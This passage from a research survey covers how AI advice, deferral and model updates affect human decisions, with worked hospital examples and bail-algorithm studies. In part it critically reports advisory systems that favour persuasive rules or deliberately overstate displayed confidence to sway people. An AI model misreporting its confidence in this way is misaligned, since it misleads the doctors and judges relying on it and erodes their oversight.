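*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds this kind of reaction into the classifier's training. In its model, people keep their own answer whenever they feel confident. When they are unsure, they accept the recommendation with a probability equal to how often the classifier agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about. If it contradicts them on 30% of those cases, they accept 70% of its recommendations on the rest. Correcting people when they feel confident can therefore make them less likely to accept recommendations when they are unsure, even if the corrections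 are right.

Amin and colleagues tested several training goals on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects. They simulated human decisions using accuracy and confidence data from a pilot study with 4,644 human labels. Without advice, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

| Training goal | Classifier alone | Person with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate on all pictures | 69.9% | 69.1% |
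| Agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Maximise the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two classifiers, one trained to agree and one to be right where people are unsure | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training for the team lowered the classifier's own accuracy by about five points and raised the team's by almost two. The pair of classifiers did better still. For each picture, the system shows the recommendation of the more confident classifier.

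That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the two classifiers together were right 82.6% of the time without any person. Amin and colleagues had also stopped training each classifier early, at about human accuracy, so that people would have something to contribute. A more serious worry is that one of the classifiers learns to repeat what people already think. This does no harm in the simulation, because confident people there never change their minds. But a real doctor who might have accepted a correction would instead see the program confirm the mistake.

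### Decide which contradictions to show

A hospital that keeps its current classifier can still decide whether to show the doctor each recommendation. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski and colleagues make this decision using their formula for the cost of contradictions, which requires the acceptance probability, *P*, and the cost of reconciling, α.

Suppose the question has two possible answers and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. If the classifier contradicts the doctor and is right with probability *q*, the doctor is right with probability 1 − *q*, so switching lowers the expected loss by *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. If the doctor is equally likely to switch to right and wrong advice, the recommendation is worth giving only if

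*P*(2*q* − 1) > α.

With α = 0.1, ten contradictions count as much as one mistake. If the recommendation is 80% likely to be right and the doctor accepts half of such advice, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the program should show it. If the recommendation is 60% likely to be right and the doctor accepts 30% of such advice, the left side is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the program should not show it, even though the classifier is more likely to be right than the doctor.

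In the readmission example, contradictions help on average for younger patients and do harm for older ones, so the program should show every contradiction for younger patients and none for older ones. The doctor would then get about 898 decisions right per 1,000, compared with 880 when the program shows every contradiction, and would have 144 fewer contradictions to consider.

The program also has to withhold recommendations in a way that doesn't reveal them. If it confirmed the doctor's answer whenever its recommendation matched and showed nothing only when its recommendation differed, the doctor could work out the hidden recommendation.

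### How TeamRules works

Wolczynski and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm called TeamRules, which chooses both what to recommend and when. Its recommendations come from if-then rules that the person can read. A hospital's rule might be "if the patient lives alone and has had three admissions this year, predict readmission".

1. The expert judges a set of practice cases, states a confidence in each answer, and then accepts or rejects advice from an ordinary classifier.
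2. From these responses, the developers build a model that predicts the acceptance probability from the expert's confidence and the confidence attached to the advice.
3. A standard program generates a large number of candidate rules from past cases.
4. TeamRules starts with no rules, which means no advice. It repeatedly tries adding, removing or replacing a rule, concentrating on cases that contribute most to the team's loss. It keeps changes that lower the total loss, and early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse set to avoid getting stuck.
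5. When a new case arrives, the expert judges it first. If a rule applies and contradicts the expert, a separate model estimates how likely each answer is to be right. TeamRules shows the recommendation only if the expected loss is lower than with silence.

The confidence shown with a recommendation is the rule's accuracy on the past cases it covered. If the rule was right on 45 of 50 such cases, the expert sees 90%. Because people accept confident advice more often, the search favours rules that are convincing as well as accurate.

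*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes an earlier version that gave advice only when the person was at least 50% likely to accept it. That cutoff withheld some advice worth giving. With α = 0.1, for example, a recommendation that is 90% likely to be right is worth giving to someone who is 40% likely to accept it, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

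Wolczynski and colleagues tested the newer version on data about heart disease, loans and employees leaving their jobs. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that always advised and with versions of TeamRules that ignored the probability that the expert would accept advice, the burden of reconciling contradictory advice, or both. TeamRules added the most value overall and avoided the losses that the others caused. In one heart disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and the ordinary classifier 78%. The classifier made the expert's results worse even when the burden of reconciling was set to zero, while TeamRules could still improve them. The researchers simulated all the experts, basing their acceptance behaviour on earlier studies of real people.

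### An overconfident expert

One of the simulated experts diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men and 60% of women, but was 97.5% confident about both. Wolczynski and colleagues got the idea from real doctors, who misdiagnose heart failure more often in women. They set α at 0.1.

This expert needs help with female patients but is hard to persuade. The ordinary classifier often contradicted the expert about both men and women. Its advice was less accurate and less confident than TeamRules's, and it made the results worse overall. TeamRules contradicted the expert less often, and 65% of its advice was about women, although most of the patients were men. The expert was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the ordinary classifier.

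The version that ignored the acceptance probability also gave highly accurate advice about women, but with too little confidence to convince the expert, who rejected more of it.

Designing advice for a simulated expert is easier than for a real one, because the simulated expert's behaviour follows a known formula. However, Wolczynski and colleagues also tested TeamRules with a wrong model of the expert. As they added errors to the predicted acceptance probabilities, TeamRules brought less benefit but still mostly avoided doing harm.

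### Tests with real users

Nobody seems to have tested TeamRules with real users, but Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a simpler rule for selective advice. They recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 50 released defendants and estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or commit another crime before trial. After each estimate, a program determined whether to show a risk algorithm's estimate, and the person could then revise their own.

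Noti and Chen trained the program to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person, using 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. They ignored whether the person would accept the advice. In the table, the score is 1 minus the squared error, and the last two columns treat any estimate above 30% as high risk.

| Advice shown | Score | Advice adopted exactly | Harmless defendants rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
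|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 68% | 39% | 44% |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% | 23% | 51% |
| Exactly when it was better than the person's estimate | 0.825 | 72% | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice beat constant advice but random advice did not, so it mattered which cases the program chose. It chose correctly 74% of the time. The last row, for which the researchers used the true outcomes, shows how much more a better choice could achieve. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with selective advice. Those people did better than the algorithm on another measure, which uses the plain error instead of its square.

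People with selective advice scored higher, but the kind of mistake they made also changed. They missed more than half of the defendants who later broke the terms of their release. A court that considers those mistakes especially serious might prefer constant advice.

People seem to follow advice more when they see less of it. Among people who received advice on randomly chosen cases, those who happened to get less of it followed it more. Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before seeing it. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too, although their estimates of zero had been more accurate than average. People who received selective advice kept estimating zero about as often as those who received none. A person who learns to imitate the classifier has less to add to it.

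*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with TeamRules, examined how withholding advice affects people's willingness to accept it later. In the study, 455 people made eight financial decisions, giving their own answer to each before any advice. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth. The others always got advice. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to change their answer.

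| | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The effect of silence differed significantly between experts and non-experts, although the small fall among non-experts could be due to chance. Among experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. When the AI always advised, acceptance among experts whose first answers were wrong fell from 57% to 41% over the session. When the AI was sometimes silent, it rose from 61% to 67%.

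Experts who had experienced silence also reported less mental effort, which the researchers consider the likely reason for the increase. This fits the idea that reconciling advice with one's own judgment is tiring. But their analysis attributed only about 2 percentage points of the increase to reported effort, so most of it remains unexplained.

Because advice was withheld at random, this experiment doesn't test the TeamRules rule. All the advice given was good, so the experiment also can't show whether people would accept more bad advice as well. It does suggest that the probability of accepting advice isn't fixed. TeamRules evaluates each recommendation separately, so it leaves out the possibility that withholding one makes a confident doctor more receptive to later ones, or makes an unsure doctor feel abandoned.

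### Choosing without a first answer

TeamRules and Noti and Chen's program both need the person to judge first. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) propose a method that chooses in advance which cases get advice. It estimates how often people make mistakes on each kind of case with and without advice. The value of showing the advice is the reduction in mistakes. If a hospital can show advice on only 30% of cases, the method picks the 30% with the highest value, leaving out any where advice would increase mistakes.

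Choosing which recommendations to give requires decisions on the same cases from people who saw the advice and people who didn't. There is no need to model separately when people accept advice, because the mistakes they make with it already reflect whether they follow it.

On existing records of people sorting fraudulent emails from real ones, accuracy was about 79% without advice, 76% with it, and 81% with selective advice. Giacchetta and colleagues also tried showing advice on the cases a classifier found hardest, but this never beat giving no advice, since advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

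They then ran two studies with 545 people, comparing advice that the program chose to show with advice that people requested. When identifying noisy pictures, people were right 80% of the time with the program's choice and 77% with their own. On emails they were right 82% and 83% of the time, which is not a significant difference. People followed 85% of the email advice that the program showed unasked, compared with 96% on the same emails when they had requested it. If they had always followed the advice the program showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time. A hospital might therefore benefit more from well-timed advice if doctors felt that they had asked for it. The studies had no group that always saw advice, so they don't show whether selective advice beats constant advice with live users.

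### Accuracy and persuasion

Fitting advice to what a person will accept can leave their worst mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the overconfident heart expert accepted only 10% of contradictions about women. With α = 0.1, the expected benefit of even a recommendation that was certain to be right would only equal α, so the program would show no contradictions for the patients the expert most often gets wrong. A hospital can prevent this by setting α to zero where correct decisions matter more than the doctor's time. The program then shows every contradiction that is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the doctor rarely accepts them.

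When the expert is stubborn, TeamRules looks for more convincing rules, so it might sacrifice accuracy for persuasion. Wolczynski and colleagues answer that the displayed confidence is a true property of the rule, not a number chosen for effect, but their own results show the limits of this answer. In another simulation, missing heart disease was treated as three times as bad as a false alarm, and the expert missed 40% of cases among younger patients. TeamRules corrected 71% of those misses, compared with 49% for the ordinary classifier. But across all patients, when its recommendation contradicted the expert's judgment, TeamRules showed an average confidence of 87% and was right only 35% of the time.

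Advice that is right 35% of the time can still be worth giving when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but the expert has been told it is right 87% of the time. A rule's overall accuracy, like any calibrated figure, can be far higher than its accuracy on cases where a good expert disagrees. The ordinary classifier had a similar gap, with 96% confidence and 34% accuracy, so the problem is not unique to TeamRules. But it is a greater concern with an algorithm that selects rules partly for their power to convince, because the algorithm may favor rules whose accuracy is overstated.

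Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately overstated the AI's confidence. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then changed the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. This worked in tests with hundreds of people on four tasks. It may stop working once people find out that the confidence is overstated, and it would mislead a doctor who applies the acceptance threshold to the displayed number.

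Noti and Chen deal with the problem by separating the algorithm that estimates risk from the program that advises people. They train the risk algorithm only to be accurate, and the advising program can show or hide its estimates but never change them. The advising program could still mislead someone by showing a one-sided selection of unaltered estimates, but a hospital can check for that by looking at the hidden ones.

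### Handing cases to the person

In learning to defer, the program makes the final decision on some cases and hands the rest to a person, so no one has to choose whether to accept its recommendation. David Madras and colleagues described this approach in 2018, and much of the later research on combining people and classifiers builds on it.

Training counts the program's loss on each case it keeps, and the person's loss plus a penalty for the person's effort on each case it hands over. With the payoffs used for the acceptance threshold, the program should keep exactly those cases on which a rational person would accept its recommendation. But here the program applies the threshold, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the person is stubborn, tired or too trusting. As with training for team utility, the classifier can specialise, because its accuracy on the cases it hands over doesn't matter.

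In the readmission example, the program would decide on the younger patients and the doctor on the older ones.

| | Right decisions per 1,000 | Utility per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor judges everyone, then sees contradictions about younger patients only | 898 | 0.49 |
| Program decides on younger patients, doctor on older ones | 910 | 0.60 |

Deferral does better here because the doctor no longer rejects good advice about younger patients or spends time judging their cases. But no doctor looks at those patients, so nobody would notice the young man who never takes his tablets, or a change in the hospital's records that makes the classifier fail. Bansal and colleagues add that trust still needs to be considered in the remaining cases if a person has the final say on them.

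If the law requires a doctor to decide every case, the hospital can come close to the same result by showing recommendations immediately for younger patients and hiding them for older ones. The doctor can then accept most of them quickly and still override the one for the patient with the untouched tablets.

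## Update a classifier that people have learned to use

Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a classifier can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example because the hospital changes its records software or because wealthier people move into the area. Developers can fix this by retraining the classifier on recent data. But a doctor who has spent months learning where to trust the classifier still has a mental model of the old version, and the new version may fail on patients for whom the doctor has stopped checking the recommendations.

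### How a better classifier makes decisions worse

Suppose the hospital updates the readmission classifier, and the new version is right for 86% of younger patients and 99% of older ones. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 91.2%. The doctor doesn't know what has changed, and keeps accepting recommendations for younger patients and overriding them for older ones.

| | Right on 600 younger | Right on 400 older | Right per 1,000 | Utility per case |
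|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, doctor accepts on younger only | 570 | 340 | 910 | 0.60 |
| Update, same habits | 516 | 340 | 856 | 0.384 |
| Update, doctor overrides everything | 510 | 340 | 850 | 0.30 |
| Update, doctor accepts everything | 516 | 396 | 912 | 0.648 |

While the doctor keeps the old habits, utility falls from 0.60 to 0.384, because the doctor accepts 54 more wrong recommendations for younger patients. Once the doctor relearns when to accept recommendations, utility rises to 0.648. The updated classifier is 86% accurate on younger patients, which is still above the 82.5% threshold, so the doctor should keep accepting those recommendations and start accepting the ones for older patients too.

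The doctor could easily learn the opposite from experience. The new mistakes are on younger patients, where the doctor follows the advice and sees it fail. The improvement is on older patients, where the doctor ignores the recommendations and may never find out how good they have become. If the failures lead the doctor to distrust the classifier altogether, utility drops to 0.30.

Even a doctor who learns the right lesson may need a long time to make up the loss. Compared with the old classifier, the new one loses 0.216 per patient while the doctor keeps the old habits, and gains only 0.048 per patient after relearning. If relearning takes 1,000 patients, the hospital needs another 4,500 to make up the loss. Most of that gain comes from saving the doctor's time. Counting only right decisions, the hospital makes 54 fewer during those 1,000 patients and then 2 more per 1,000, so it would need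 another 27,000 patients.

### Compatible updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a way to measure this risk. An update is compatible with a person's mental model if it stays right on every case where the person trusts the classifier and the old version was right. If it stays right on everything the old version got right, it is compatible with anyone's mental model. Few updates achieve this, so developers can measure how close they come:

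compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update makes no new errors. The table shows the scores in the readmission example if the two versions make their mistakes independently within each age group.

| | Old right, new wrong | Old wrong, new right | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 80 | 26 | 86% |
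| Older patients | 3 | 119 | 99% |
| All patients | 83 | 145 | 90% |

Although the overall score is 90%, 80 of the 83 lost answers are about patients for whom the doctor accepts the recommendation. The hospital therefore needs to calculate a separate score for each group and compare it with the new version's accuracy. The two are equal if knowing whether the old version was right about a case doesn't help predict whether the new version is. A score below that accuracy means that the update fails unusually often on cases the old version got right.

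### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in a 150-round version of the Marvin game. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. The compatible update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The incompatible update also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right.

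Players did better after a compatible update than with no update. After an incompatible update, they did worse than players who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary. Their performance dropped and then stabilised again.

The game's payoffs made relearning expensive. For a player who always knew where Marvin failed, the update's extra accuracy was worth about 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, but accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. An incompatible update could still be worthwhile where mistakes do less harm or people will use the new version for years.

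### Training a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 real records and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one.

| Prediction | Linear classifier, AUC | Compatibility | Neural network, AUC | Compatibility |
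|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit default | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six updates were better at prediction, but each got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old version got right. Going from 200 training records to 5,000 is an unusually large change, and a classifier trained on only 200 probably gets some answers right by luck. A hospital that adds a year of records to a mature classifier's training data would probably lose fewer right answers.

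Ordinary training doesn't distinguish new errors from old ones. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, for errors on cases the old version got right:

training loss = log-loss + *w* × (log-loss if the old version was right, otherwise 0)

With *w* = 1, the loss on those cases counts double. Raising *w* makes the update more compatible and, eventually, less accurate. In all three domains, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was poorly calibrated.

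The trade-off can be well worth making. Suppose the penalty produces a readmission classifier that is right on 95% of younger patients and 85% of older ones, or 91% overall. Utility would stay at 0.60 while the doctor kept the old habits, and rise to 0.64 once the doctor began to accept every recommendation. The hospital would give up 0.008 in utility per case in the long run to avoid the fall to 0.384.

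The penalty treats all new errors alike, but new errors on older patients don't affect a doctor who overrides the classifier for those patients. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fits the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. The drawback is that different people then use different classifiers. Hatherley describes a similar problem when hospitals each update a classifier on their own data. A doctor who works at two of them could get different advice about identical patients.

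The compatibility score also depends on the threshold the hospital sets between high and low risk, so it is hard to use with classifiers that only rank patients. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a compatibility score for rankings and a training method to improve it. On records of deaths in hospital, the method raised the score by 0.019 without making the predictions worse. Both scores require known right answers, and Hatherley points out that medicine doesn't always have them. For example, doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis or test for it.

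### Updates to language models

Language model researchers use the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after an update. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the share of the old version's right answers that became negative flips (1 minus the compatibility score) in five updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On a broad multiple-choice test, the updates lost 25–29% of the old right answers, although four of the five raised accuracy. On school mathematics problems, they lost 3–24%.

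Many of the correct multiple-choice answers lost in updates may have been lucky guesses. The old versions got only about 28–42% of the questions right, and they tended to give the lost answers with low confidence. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages may not apply to them.

Even a small improvement can be risky. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, when the new version was only slightly better than the old one. An add-on trained for compatibility reduced these flips while keeping most of the improvement.

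An update can also remove behaviour that users never asked for but had come to expect. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 for whether their answers met particular requirements. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases, and drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements not stated in the prompt. Stating every requirement has a drawback, because the models met stated requirements less often, on average, when the prompt listed more of them. Replacing another part of the system carries a similar risk. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the questions that get worse results after an upgrade to the component that finds documents for a language model.

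*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews methods that limit negative flips during training and others that keep the old version running and choose between the two versions' answers. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In their best result, on 164 programming problems, this recovered 5 of 17 lost answers, for a net gain of three correct answers. Two other tests showed no net gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu also picked their warning signals after seeing the results, so the method might do worse in practice.

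Training methods can have a similar drawback. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting what a classifier has already learned may stop it from properly learning the categories an update adds.

### Whether people notice and adapt

People can easily miss a large change. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with a face-recognition program. Each person did eight searches, which used either an old or a new version at random. The new version found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, and returned an average of 20 candidates instead of 378. Yet when participants judged whether the version had changed since their previous search, they were right only 49% of the time. When it hadn't changed, they thought it had in 62% of cases.

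Participants picked out 63% of the correct matches in the new version's results and 56% in the old version's, and made false identifications about equally often with both. They had little time to get used to either version, so the experiment doesn't show what regular users would notice.

Mohanty and colleagues then followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website who knew about the new version and could switch between the two. They preferred the new version for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Nobody had told them what had changed, and they gave contradictory explanations. Some thought the new version was faster, although both took equally long.

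*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gives a reason to expect people to relearn slowly. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 AI recommendations, learned after each one whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the change was on average close to what an ideal statistical learner would have made. They were more likely to change it after a bigger surprise. Rounding may have hidden small changes, and the AI in the experiment was never updated. But a fall in accuracy from 95% to 86% adds only one mistake for every 11 younger patients, so a doctor could easily treat each one as bad luck.

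Showing people where two versions differ can help them judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat had 280 people correct the moves of a program playing a simple game. After each of five rounds, participants chose between the current version and an update that could be better or worse. Some watched both versions play on the board they had just corrected, and others on a board where the versions' scores differed most. When the update was worse overall, 42.0% of the first group's choices were right, compared with 72.7% of the second group's. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

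A hospital could similarly show doctors past patients on whom the old and new classifiers disagree. In the readmission example, the old classifier is right on 80 of the 106 younger patients in this group, and the new one is right on 119 of the 122 older patients. Doctors would also need to know that the new classifier is still right on 86% of all younger patients, or they might start to override it for that age group.

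### A checklist for updates

Before release:

- Run both versions on the same recent cases with known outcomes. For each kind of case, compare their accuracy and count the right answers lost and gained.
- Find out which recommendations people now accept, and estimate the team's results both with those habits and after relearning.
- If too many new errors fall where people accept, retrain with the penalty or keep the old version for those cases.

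When telling users:

- Say when the classifier will change, where it has become better or worse, and what to do differently. Hatherley suggests short "update cards" for such information, but warns that they become impractical if updates come every other day and may overload users.
- Show examples on which the two versions disagree, along with the new accuracy for each group.

After release:

- Track acceptance and accuracy separately for each kind of case. In the readmission example, the hospital should look for doctors who still override on older patients or have begun to override on younger ones.
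- Keep running the old version in the background, and be ready to restore it if people accept many more wrong recommendations than before.

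## Check overrides in courts and public services

To check whether overrides improve decisions, an agency needs to know how each case turned out. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether the defendant comes back. But a detained defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary.

This makes some overrides look better than others. If a judge releases a defendant the algorithm recommended detaining, any misconduct appears in the records. But the records show no misconduct when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, so that override looks like a success. A court that counted only visible failures would therefore rate its strictest judges highest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

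### Estimating the missing outcomes

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided the problem when studying bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there requires judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again. An algorithm scores each defendant on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges can override it for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020.

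Which judge gets a case depends on who is on shift, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place it is practically random. The judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues use these differences as follows:

1. Choose a risk score as a cutoff, and take all defendants at or below it. An algorithm with this cutoff would release them all.
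2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group the judge released, and how many of those released went on to misconduct.
3. Draw a line through the judges' figures and extend it to 100% release. This estimates the misconduct rate if everybody in the group had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

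The invented numbers below illustrate the third step.

| | Share of the group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 12.0% |
| Judge B | 80% | 12.5% |
| Judge C | 90% | 13.0% |
| Line extended | 100% | 13.5% |

The last step separates skill from leniency by comparing a judge's misconduct rate with that of an algorithm that releases the same number of people. If the judge agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest and overrides it only to release more people, the two rates will be the same. If the judge's rate is higher, the judge has released riskier people than the algorithm would have.

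### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changes from release to detention. Albright found that recommendations themselves also changed bail decisions in Kentucky.

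Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The 90% and 10% estimates are the same in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points, compared with about 12 points for the 90% estimate.

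The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released later committed misconduct. If the judges had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the rate among detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

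The method assumes that the line in the third step predicts well what happens at 100% release. Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumes the best case for the judges. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. A calculation that did not use the random assignment could only place that share between 0% and 98%.

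Judges might also have goals that the misconduct rate leaves out. For example, some may worry more about violent crime than missed court dates. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave almost the same result, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they had about the same experience, politics and demographic background. The only characteristic that clearly predicted performance was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

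Both groups used the facts that the algorithm also had in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a program to predict each judge's decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had simply followed their own predicted habits, the two groups would have had almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges improved on their predicted decisions, and the others did worse than theirs, so the difference seems to come from how judges use information the algorithm lacks:

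- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it.
- They set money bail about 10 points more often, which requires a guess about what the defendant can pay. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
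- They overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 points fewer of the other defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges hardly changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges also said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

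The evidence on individual judges is noisy. The better group includes every judge who was less than 90% likely to be doing worse than the algorithm, so some of them probably were doing worse. But performance was fairly stable, so the ranking reflects more than luck. A judge who did one point worse than another in the first half of their cases was likely to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

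### A randomised trial in Dane County

The other way to deal with missing outcomes is to show the recommendation in some cases and withhold it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores defendants on their criminal history and age and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the assessment only if the number was even.

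*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |
| Tool recommended bail, judge required none | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
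| Tool recommended no bail, judge required it | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

When the judge had not seen the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in just over 30% of cases. When the judge had seen it, the judge overrode it in 24% of cases. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement by only about a fifth.

The trial can show whether the recommendations changed the number of mistakes, even though nobody knows the total. The table below uses counts from Imai and colleagues' paper. The outcome to avoid is a new crime.

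| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| No bail, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| No bail, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Bail required | 25.2% | 25.6% |

One kind of mistake is releasing somebody who commits a new crime, which happened 1.1 percentage points less often when the judge saw the recommendation. The other is requiring bail from somebody who would have committed no crime if released without bail. The court cannot observe this second mistake directly, but because the assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of such defendants. If 0.7 percentage points more of them went free without bail in one group, 0.7 points fewer had to post bail in that group.

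Mistakes fell by just under two points overall, which could easily be chance. A simple comparison of these counts has a margin of error of about seven points, so the first year's data cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in their more careful analysis.

The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the court had the assessment and 27% when it didn't, even though decisions had moved modestly towards the recommendations. The researchers' best guess is that the tool predicted misconduct poorly in Dane County and that bail decisions changed the behaviour of few defendants, only about 5% by their estimate. If that is right, even perfect overrides would barely have reduced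 crime, though they could have spared harmless people from paying bail.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, and nobody knows what would have happened to people the tool would have released but the judge did not. Researchers can therefore only calculate a range for how the tool would have done. Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the data do not show whether the judge's or the tool's decisions were better.

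The best rule they found for when to show the recommendation was to show it only for defendants with high scores on every kind of risk. This would have reduced mistakes by about one point compared with never showing it.

### How the set-up changes the judge

A trial like the one in Dane County assumes that showing the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The Dane County data come from a single judge, who saw the assessment in only half of the cases. People like to decide consistently, so the judge may have ignored the assessment even when it was shown.

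Raji and Liu model three ways in which a judge's responsiveness, or acceptance probability, could depend on the set-up:

| What the judge has experienced | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|
| Recommendations in a larger share of cases | Rises |
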